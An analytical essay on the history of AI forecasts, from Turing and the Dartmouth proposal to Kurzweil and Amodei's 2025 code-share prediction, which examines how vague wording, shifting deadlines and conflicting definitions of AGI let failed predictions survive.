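# How vague AI predictions survive repeated failure

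## Seventy years of predictions about intelligent machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as hold a conversation, prove a theorem or learn from a mistake. Predictions about when such machines would arrive are older than the name. The British mathematician Alan Turing made one in 1950, five years before the American mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a proposal. Researchers, executives and futurists have kept making them since. Most of the dates they chose have passed without the machine they described, but the general expectation that machines as capable as people will arrive fairly soon has survived.

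A few of these predictions appear in almost every history of the field, often shortened or misdated. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down many of the original texts and concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the most famous ones. Whether a prediction came true often depends on its exact wording.

### Turing, Dartmouth and the chess champion

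In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play this game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a survey of such forecasts, at one point shortens this to a prediction that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2000. That suggests a stronger claim than Turing made, since his prediction only required the machine to fool the interrogator three times in ten.

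Computers had the storage Turing predicted before 2000, since 10⁹ binary digits is only about 125 megabytes, but they could not yet hold the conversation he predicted. The chatbots released to the public from 2022 onwards hold conversations of that length, and far longer ones, every day. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People who did so in 2000 could still expect to be contradicted, and that remains true today.

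*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) requested support for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The group would work from the conjecture that a machine can simulate any feature of intelligence. Its goals were machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. McCarthy and his colleagues thought "a significant advance" was possible on at least one of these in a single summer, but they named no test for such an advance. They blamed slow progress more on a shortage of good programs than on weak computers. Half a century after the workshop, McCarthy said it had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought" (quoted by Muehlhauser from Nils Nilsson's history of the field). Machines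 now use language fluently and solve many problems that only people could solve in 1955.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs that found proofs in mathematics, made the boldest list of predictions. Simon delivered their paper to the Operations Research Society of America in 1957, and it was published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a blog post, quotes it at length. They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would also "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording of the last prediction, that most theories in psychology would take the form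 of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". The blog post cuts the quotation off after "qualitative statements", which turns a daring claim into a nearly empty one, because almost any psychological theory consists of qualitative statements.

Simon admitted that working examples were "still very few". One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music that "a competent judge" had found interesting. When the ten years ended, no computer was close to winning the chess title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. AI systems now find and prove important new theorems. Whether the music prediction has come true depends on which critics one asks. Most theories in psychology still do not take the form that Simon and Newell expected.

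The same speech contained a larger claim with no deadline. "In a visible future", Simon said, the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". A *Letter to the Editor* in the journal that had printed the paper responded to the tone with a "Principle of Optimism" for would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." Four decades later, a philosopher asked Simon for the reference. In his emailed reply, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon (1998) said that the four predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test and advised reading the whole article.

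### The predictions of the 1960s

Simon also wrote the most quoted sentence of the period, which predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". It is usually dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to a 1960 essay, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. No machine could do this in either year. In 2026, machines do a large share of desk work but much less of the work that needs hands and legs.

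The rest of Simon's essay is more careful than that sentence. He went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs involving rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting human-level machines. The doubt is reasonable, but this argument for it is weaker than it looks. Comparative advantage concerns what each party does relatively best, so it can make sense to give work to someone who is worse at everything. Langlois (2002) explains this in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* with the case of a manager who is also the better secretary. Simon could therefore have meant "any work" literally and still expected people to have jobs. Langlois finds that Simon's forecast about those jobs, which is rarely quoted, has held up remarkably well.

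Irving John Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, revised his estimate several times, and Muehlhauser collected the versions. In 1959 Good estimated that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means some time between 1972 and 1989. This assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 his estimate was 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one that would far surpass the cleverest person in every kind of intellectual work, would exist before the end of the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10". No ultraintelligent machine existed by the end of the century, and no system in late 2026 meets his definition, which requires superiority in every intellectual activity at once. He was more accurate about method, since Good (1965),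 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading systems are very large artificial neural networks.

Marvin Minsky, one of the four people who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online list, joins the two statements without marking the omitted text and counts a generation as thirty years, which sets the deadline at 1997. In that year machines did a number of narrow tasks well and little else. Nearly sixty years after Minsky wrote, few compartments of intellect are wholly beyond machines, and people still disagree about whether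 the problem is "substantially solved".

Minsky may not have said the words that make him look worst. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), published in *Life* magazine, quoted him as promising "in from three to eight years" a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Other researchers supposedly found this a little hopeful and estimated fifteen years. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the quotation. Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said many of the direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

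Minsky later said he had expected such a machine in anywhere from four to four hundred years, but this is not solid evidence either, since Muehlhauser found no trace of him saying so before 1981. The quotation is best left out of any tally of failed forecasts, and so is the fifteen-year estimate, which rests on the same reporter. No such machine existed in 1978 or 1985. Chatbots can now discuss Shakespeare and tell a joke, but people still do most of the work of greasing cars.

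### Moravec and Kurzweil

After about 1973, few experts predicted when human-level machines would arrive. The next well-known forecasts came from people who estimated the computing power of the human brain and extrapolated when computers would match it. According to the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. Computing power kept growing, but computers still lacked those abilities in 2010. They gained many of them over the following fifteen years.

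The inventor Ray Kurzweil's best-known date has not yet arrived. Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling it a "key (and consistent)" prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. According to the Archive, he predicted in his 1999 book that computers would routinely pass it by 2019, which is hard to reconcile with "consistent". But the Archive is weak evidence that he was inconsistent, because it shortens Minsky's words without marking the cut. No machine routinely passed the test in 2019. Chatbots released since then have made the 2029 date look unremarkable, though it would not have seemed so in 1999.

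### Forecasts and promises

Turing's estimate was a forecast, meaning a claim that some event will happen, by a date or with a probability. He asked his readers only to keep proved facts apart from conjectures. The Dartmouth proposal, by McCarthy and his colleagues, was a promise, meaning a claim about a future technology that is used to ask other people for money, time or support now. Many statements are both. Simon told a professional society that computers would soon take on the executive decisions its own methods had barely touched, and his title presented this as the society's next advance.

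A forecast fails if the event has not happened by the predicted date, but a promise can succeed as soon as somebody accepts it. The funder then pays and the laboratory hires staff, regardless of what the machine later does.

A forecast is vague if it leaves open what event would count, by when, how likely it is, or who decides. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704 computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. He named an event but no date, and John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

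| Prediction | Event | Date | Probability | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game, 1950 | Interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | "About fifty years" | Not given | An average interrogator |
| Chess, 1957 | Computer is world champion | Ten years | Not given | The rules of the championship |
| Music, 1957 | Critics accept its aesthetic value | Ten years | Not given | Unnamed critics |
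| Ultraintelligent machine, 1965 | Far surpasses people in all intellectual activities | By 2000 | Above one half | Nobody named |
| AI "substantially solved", 1967 | Few "compartments of intellect" left | "A generation" | Not given ("I am convinced") | Nobody named |

It was clear in 1967 that the chess prediction had failed, and clear by 1997 that the kind of event it predicted had happened. Good's prediction is the only one of the five that gives anything like a probability, and a forecaster who says "more probable than not" may expect to be wrong almost half the time. Armstrong and Sotala treat Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 as specific enough to check as it stands. That is generous, since the sentence they quote does not specify how long the test lasts or who picks the judges.

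### Studying what a prediction does

The sociology of expectations studies how people make claims about future technology, pass them on and act on them. It grew up in Europe in the 1990s and early 2000s. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, list among its main works a 1993 study by Harro van Lente, a 1998 paper by van Lente and Arie Rip, and a 2000 volume by Nik Brown and others. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the change of approach as one from "looking into the future to looking at the future". They studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients, where hopes and disappointments had accumulated long before the technique was in routine use. The field looks first at a prediction's effects and only later at whether it comes true, because a prediction can draw attention, steer research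 and justify spending from the day it is made, before anyone can check it. Van Lente, in *Harro van Lente (H.)*, a profile of his work, calls this the "performativity" of expectations. Brown and Michael, who remark that "the past is littered with failed futures", insist that whether a prediction comes true is a separate question.

They add that the people involved know this well, which makes the case of AI puzzling. By the mid-1970s, on Muehlhauser's reading, most AI researchers understood that the early timetables had been badly wrong, and older researchers later warned younger ones against repeating the mistake. People predicted new dates anyway, and listeners kept taking the general idea seriously.

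The record of early AI predictions looks more uniformly reckless than it was, partly because historians choose which predictions to quote for their boldness. Most early papers in the field gave no view on how fast it would move, and some eminent people were cautious. Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In 1960, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider cited an estimate that people and computers would work together for about fifteen years before machines could do much thinking alone, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

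A larger reason the predictions survived is that their direction was often right. AI in late 2026 does much of what these people predicted, though later than they expected: it beats any human at chess, converses, composes, writes software and proves new theorems. The repeated failures were mostly in the dates. Those errors still mattered, because a funder in 1965 who planned around Good's date of 1978 would not have been helped by AI getting close to the machine half a century later.

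## How loose wording keeps a forecast from being proved wrong

To show that a forecast failed, people have to know what would have counted as failure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who runs forecasting contests, thinks famous commentators rarely make this clear. In a class published by Edge (2015), he said that they describe vivid scenarios but give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. His research group, the Good Judgment Project, ran into this problem when it wanted to test such commentators against its own best forecasters. According to the group's *Revolutionizing the interviewing of alpha pundits* (2015), commentators rarely make testable claims, and their forecasts can "later be spun as correct no matter what happens".

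AI forecasts often don't say clearly what will happen, how likely it is, when it will happen, or who will judge the result. Each gap gives people a different way to count a failed forecast as correct.

### What would count

Minsky never specified how much of AI could remain unsolved once it was "substantially solved". Thirty years later, in 1997, an admirer could therefore have cited Deep Blue to defend his forecast, even though a critic could have cited almost every other problem in AI against it.

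An invented example shows how much loose wording can help a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster announces that within ten years machines will translate as well as people. On a strict reading, this covers every kind of text, including poetry and contracts. On a middle reading, it covers ordinary business documents. On a loose reading, machines only have to match people on one easy kind of text, such as weather reports. Suppose the strict reading has a 5 per cent chance of coming true, the middle one 30 per cent and the loose one 70 per cent. If a stricter reading comes true, so do the looser ones, because a machine that translates everything well also translates weather reports well.

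A forecaster who commits to the strict reading in advance will be right 5 per cent of the time. One who waits ten years and then picks whichever reading fits can claim success 70 per cent of the time, because the loose reading holds that often, including whenever a stricter one does. Out of 100 cases, the 70 claimed successes include 5 in which machines translate everything, 25 in which they get as far as business documents, and 40 in which they manage only the easy texts. So when this forecaster claims success, the chance that the strict reading holds is 5/70, or about 7 per cent.

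Nesting limits the advantage. If the three readings were independent, the chance that at least one came true would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.30, or about 80 per cent.

Listeners care about a past success mainly because it suggests that the forecaster knows something. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, gives the size of that effect:

odds of skill afterwards = odds of skill before × (chance of success if skilled ÷ chance of success if unskilled)

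Suppose an unskilled forecaster has the chances above, and a skilled one does somewhat better on both the strict and the loose reading.

| Reading | Skilled forecaster | Unskilled forecaster | Success multiplies odds of skill by | Chance of skill, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 5% | 4 | 80% |
| Loose | 75% | 70% | about 1.07 | about 52% |

A strict success multiplies the odds that a forecaster is skilled by 4, but a loose one multiplies them by only about 1.07. It would take about twenty independent loose successes, with no misses, to match one strict success. Loose successes would still be weak evidence if skilled forecasters got more than 75 per cent of easy questions right. Even if they were never wrong, each success would multiply the odds by only 100/70, or about 1.4, because unskilled people get these questions right 70 per cent of the time. The harm comes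 when listeners remember the strict version of a forecast but the forecaster claims success on the loose one. Listeners then multiply the odds by 4 instead of 1.07.

### How likely

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalled thirteen years later in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, who had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

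Kent drew up a table that fixed "probable" at 75 per cent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" at 93 per cent, give or take about 6. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that this gave ordinary language a bogus precision. Kent thought that he and his colleagues used vague phrases because they wanted wording that seems definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility".

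A survey published alongside Kent's story found that intelligence analysts agreed closely on the meaning of "probably" but much less on some other expressions, though people often cite the story as proof that words like "probable" can mean anything. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts' most common figure for "probably" was 75 per cent, and nine in ten of them came within ten points of it. Policy officers agreed almost as closely on a figure of around 70 per cent. Only 53 per cent of analysts came within ten points of the most common answer for "possibly", and 49 per cent for "serious possibility".

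This partly contradicts Tetlock and Gardner, who write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that terms like "probably" and "likely" make forecasts impossible to judge. Wark's respondents understood both words well enough. But Wark found no consensus on "could" and "might", which fits Tetlock and Gardner's claim that a forecaster who uses them may be "saying almost anything". Wark's respondents were professionals who handled such wording at work, though, so the general public may agree less on what it means.

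A single forecast cannot be proved wrong even if it states a clear probability, because an event with a 70 per cent chance fails to happen three times in ten. A forecaster can use this to excuse a miss until misses become too frequent over many forecasts.

### By when

Wark also asked about the phrase "next few years". Almost everyone accepted that it could have a numerical meaning, but 19 per cent chose two to three years, 30 per cent chose two to four, and 34 per cent chose two to five. If a company announces a machine for "the next few years" and has not built it after four, some listeners will think it has failed and others that it still has a year left. Simon's phrase "visible future" sets no deadline at all.

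Forecasters can also loosen a date after the fact. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for the broad trend he was discussing, in which models progressed from the level of a bright school pupil to doing professional work. But a forecaster who applied it to a prediction a few months out could excuse almost any miss.

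Amodei had earlier made a forecast with a date and a probability. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the transcript of a public conversation on 10 March 2025, he was 70 or 80 per cent confident that in two, three or "maybe four years" models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners "across a whole bunch of fields". The window runs to March 2029, but the predicted event is loosely defined because he did not name the fields or explain how to compare a model with a prizewinner.

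### Who decides

Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He later graded the 2009 predictions himself and scored about 86 per cent, counting those he considered "essentially" correct. Stuart Armstrong, who had written the survey of AI forecasts with Sotala, asked volunteers to grade them instead. Their grades split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which is far below Kurzweil's own score, though Armstrong thought it was a good result for predictions made ten years ahead.

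Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019. He split Kurzweil's predictions into 105 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They had to judge the world as it was in 2019, so anything that arrived later would count as a miss. Thirty-four volunteers returned grades, rating an average of 91 statements each, and 24 of them rated all 105. Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) that these predictions did considerably worse than the earlier set, with more than half strongly wrong.

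Graders' scores differ partly because they handle predictions with several parts differently. One reader who regraded some of Kurzweil's predictions gave him 10 to 20 per cent where Armstrong had given more than 50. Armstrong had marked a prediction "weakly true" if most of it was right, whereas this reader required every part to be right. If a prediction has four independent parts, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, a grader who scores the parts separately will award about 80 per cent on average, while one who requires all four will pass the prediction only 41 per cent of the time.

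Other predictions were hard to grade because nobody could be sure what they meant. Statement 85 began "The issue is complicated" and went on to discuss the growing share of work that consists of employees' own learning. One reader asked what Kurzweil was talking about. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post about the 2009 grading, pointed out that charitable graders will tend to call a vague prediction true and less charitable ones will not. The commenter added that misunderstanding a prediction works against Kurzweil, because most claims picked at random are false. Vague wording therefore helps a forecaster who grades his own work more than one whose work is graded by strangers.

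An outside judge can also turn a loosely worded forecast into a clearer failure than it was. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years deep learning was "going to do better than radiologists". *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, marks this as missed because AI had not displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Employment is a fair test of Hinton's advice, which was bad, but it doesn't measure how well the software performed, which is what he forecast.

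### Ninety per cent of the code

In the same conversation in March 2025, Amodei made a forecast that looked much easier to check. He said "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months AI "may" be producing nearly all of it.

The deadline was clearly between 10 June and 10 September 2025, but the likelihood was less clear. "I think" suggests better than even, and "may", which he used only for the twelve-month claim, suggests less confidence. He didn't say who would judge whether the forecast had come true. His largest omission was whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which points to Anthropic's own experience. But he was answering a question about employment in general, and a listener could easily have taken him to mean all programmers.

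Within three days, Fortune (2025) had settled the question for him by reporting the figure as "90% of all the code produced". The article kept the "may" in his twelve-month claim, but a photo caption dropped it and described him as declaring that AI would write all code within a year. Kent had worried about this too, and conceded that a writer can take great care in stating the odds and still have readers who don't notice them.

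In September 2025, as the deadline arrived, Amodei said that Anthropic's model Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. He said people thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90 per cent of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90 per cent of all code at Anthropic. Amodei said this was true "on many teams", but not uniformly.

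Both exchanges appear in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the most careful grading of the forecast, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Redwood charitably took Amodei to mean Anthropic alone. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that engineers merged into a shared codebase. A minority of teams reached 90 per cent. If single-use scripts were also counted, the overall share was probably closer to 90 per cent than to 50.

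Redwood concluded that the forecast was probably false in a straightforward sense, and that it would look substantially worse as a claim about all professional programmers. This seems right, because the forecast could be true only under the broadest way of counting, which includes discarded scripts, and few people who heard "90 percent of the code" would have thought of those. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei had called the forecast true than that he had made it, and praised him for making a short-term forecast at all. If Amodei's best guess was four and a half months, he was implying a chance of about 65 percent that it would happen within six months. Redwood's writer, who had predicted that it would not, claimed to have earned a little over one "bit" of credit from him. One bit is a factor of two, so this miss should roughly double a listener's odds that the writer was the better guide.

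The share has since risen a great deal, but the published figures do not all measure the same thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report, counts lines merged into production code. Anthropic considers its figure conservative, partly because other software generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. According to a footnote, the company's leaders reach "90% or more" by adding scripts and experimental code. The Decoder, a news site, used the larger figure in its headline about the report and the smaller one in its text. An earlier Anthropic post, *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, used a looser measure, code written "with Claude Code assistance", which could include code that a person mostly typed.

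EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites Google's figure alongside a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 people estimated how much of their code AI had generated or "significantly assisted". Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reports a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Anthropic's most recent figure comes from its filing to list its shares, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered in October.

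| Code counted | AI's share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar survey: generated or significantly assisted | 42% | 2025 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic: merged code | About 50% | October 2025 | Redwood Research |
| Anthropic: written with Claude Code's assistance | 70–90% | By January 2026 | Anthropic |
| Google: new code, which engineers approve | 75% | April 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic: merged to production | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic |
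| JetBrains survey: new code | 47% | 2026 | Cross |
| Anthropic: Claude's own code | 90% | October 2026 | LeMagIT |

The share of code written by AI can be higher still if only one person is counted. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had not written any code himself for more than two months.

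By late 2026, many months after the deadline, the forecast has come true or nearly come true at Anthropic. Judging by surveys, it has not come true for programmers in general, though nobody has measured the whole industry directly. The AI Forecast Ledger correctly lists it as missed because of the deadline. But anyone who concluded from the miss that the idea was fanciful made a larger mistake than Amodei did. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80 per cent fifteen months later.

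### Claims about remote technology

The code forecast could be proved wrong because everyone knew what code was. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks some claims about future AI cannot be. Brooks (2017) lists seven common mistakes in predicting AI, one of which he calls "imagining magic". He asks the reader to picture Isaac Newton with an iPhone. Newton could see it light up, play music and display his own *Principia*, but he would have no idea how it worked, so he could not guess its limits. He might suppose that it could turn lead into gold or, since he knew nothing of batteries, that it would run forever, as a prism does.

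Brooks argues that when a technology is far beyond any that exists, "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable". When he doubted that such machines would be dangerous, people told him he did not understand how powerful they would be. He answered that this was not an argument, because nobody knew what properties the machines would have or whether they could exist.

He is right about that exchange. If the reply to every objection is that the future machine will be clever enough to get round it, no objection can succeed. But his general rule is too strong, because whether a claim can be refuted depends on its wording, and a claim about a remote technology can still include a checkable result. Nobody in 1957 knew how to build a chess champion, yet Simon and Newell's forecast could still fail because they had named a result that anyone could observe. A claim that a machine will have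 unlimited power includes no such result.

The best defense of vague forecasts is that early forecasts of anything new have to be imprecise. Nobody in 1955 could have written exact criteria for a machine that "uses language", because people learned which parts of language were hard only by trying to build one. Precise criteria can also measure the wrong thing, as the radiologist headcount did. Tetlock grants some of this. He said that commentators know the world will surprise them, so vagueness is "an essential survival skill" for them.

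Kent thought analysts could not give odds for some important events, and he wanted them to call those events "possible", with no adjective in front. Readers then know to prepare for the event, but if it happens, the forecaster has no grounds to claim credit for predicting it, because "possible" fits either outcome.

A forecast can also be imprecise without being vague. In his 1959 estimate, Good admitted a lot of ignorance but still gave a range that could turn out to be wrong, and it did. Even Licklider's "10 or 500" years would have been wrong if machines had stopped needing human partners almost at once.

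## How people who define AGI differently share an expectation of it

Minsky never defined "substantially solved", but many people have defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. Some did so carefully, but their definitions conflict. They still invest in AGI, warn against it and predict when it will arrive as if they all meant the same thing.

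The term "artificial general intelligence" began as a protest, and from the start it identified a researcher's camp more than it described what the machine would do. In 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes Goertzel's full account, in which he adds that he learned only years later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term appealed to researchers who thought that colleagues who built chess programs had lost sight of the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as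 "a pejorative" aimed at everyone else.

### Three accounts of a shared word

In 1980, the rhetoric scholar Michael McGee described how a political group can unite behind a word like "liberty" or "equality". He called such a word an ideograph, an ordinary term that commits people to an "equivocal and ill-defined normative goal". American politicians cannot oppose liberty itself, though they can attack almost any policy defended in its name. Van Lente applied the idea to technology, where "progress" works the same way. When an engineer justifies a project as progress, few colleagues will challenge that reason, even if they disagree about what technology is progressing towards.

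Arie Rip and Jan-Peter Voß put more emphasis on money and organisation. They describe an umbrella term as a broad label that lets different research programmes and funders work under one name. Nanotechnology, one of their main examples, became a label that chemists, physicists and materials scientists with little in common could all use for their work once governments opened programmes under that name. It gave officials a field they could explain to a parliament and scientists funds for research that many of them wanted to do anyway. The label also puts pressure on scientists to show that their work serves its advertised purpose.

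Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) studied people who shared physical things as well as a name. At Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in the early twentieth century, the director wanted evidence about evolution, the patron wanted a record of California's disappearing wildlife, and the trappers wanted to be paid. They didn't have to agree on what the museum was for, because they all handled the same specimens, maps and field notes, and the director made collectors record each animal in a standard way. Star and Griesemer called shared things like these boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but still recognisable to every group.

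AGI works well as an ideograph. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which is hard to object to. AGI also works well as an umbrella term, since companies that train language models, researchers who study the brain and groups that fear human extinction can all raise money under it. It works poorly as a boundary object, because no AGI exists for these groups to examine.

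People can use the same test score while disagreeing about what it means. The ARC Prize Foundation uses a test called ARC-AGI-3 to compare AI systems with people. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did very well on it in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, boasted of the score. The foundation called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the test covers only one part of intelligence.

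The accounts also differ on how a group would break up. An ideograph loses its influence when people are willing to say they don't want the goal. An umbrella term fails when funders move to another label, and a boundary object fails when the groups can no longer all use it.

In each account, agreement under a broad label develops in much the same way. Someone offers the label, each group interprets it in light of its own work, and the groups act together where their interpretations overlap. They can put off their disagreement until someone has to decide whether what the label describes has arrived.

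Suppose an economist, a neuroscientist and a programmer all predict "AGI by 2035". The economist means that machines will do most paid work, the neuroscientist that a machine will learn as efficiently as a child, and the programmer that a machine will run a software company alone. All three can honestly sign the same open letter or back the same start-up. But an outsider will think they agree on one prediction, when each has made a different one. A single forecaster who words a prediction loosely can choose a convenient meaning afterwards. These three mean different things from the start, and nobody has to settle on one meaning until 2035.

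### One system, four verdicts

Under OpenAI's April 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced this single threshold with a scale. It starts at "No AI" and rises through "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman".

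Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in the same year that the most important parts of AGI had already arrived, because language models could follow instructions across many topics, tasks and languages, and do things nobody had directly trained them to do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and others, requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a standard psychological model of human intelligence.

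GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how far apart these definitions are.

| Definition | What the machine must do | Physical work | Verdict on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not excluded | Not AGI |
| DeepMind's levels, 2023 | Match people of a given skill on a wide range of tasks | Excluded | "Emerging" AGI |
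| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Follow instructions across many topics, tasks and languages | Not required | AGI in the most important respects |
| Hendrycks and co-authors, 2025 | Match a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities | Excluded | 27 per cent |

Hendrycks and his co-authors gave the later GPT-5 a little under 60 per cent. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Under equal weights, a machine that was perfect in everything else but could not store new memories would score 90 per cent. But many jobs require people to remember what they learned on previous days, so the same machine could be a long way from AGI under OpenAI's charter.

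Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that such conflicts come from values and that more research will not remove them. Intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, because calling something intelligent both describes it and expresses approval of it. People who define AGI must therefore choose which abilities matter, and the paper sorts definitions by those choices.

Some definitions of AGI are based on economic value. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, and in 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a narrower test, in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues reject purely economic standards because people value other things too.

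Definitions of AGI also differ on whether the machine needs a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that it should be able to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize them for never explaining why. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI gradually moved away from the physical world as machines kept failing to handle objects well. The term came to mean roughly what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, which brought AGI closer without any improvement in the machines.

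People who define AGI also disagree about whether the machine has to think as people do or only get the same results, and whether it has to be a single system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares machines with individual people, but also with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity", which is a far higher standard. Most definitions cover only how well a machine achieves its goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that a definition could also require the machine to judge whether those goals are worth pursuing, which would lead engineers to build quite different machines.

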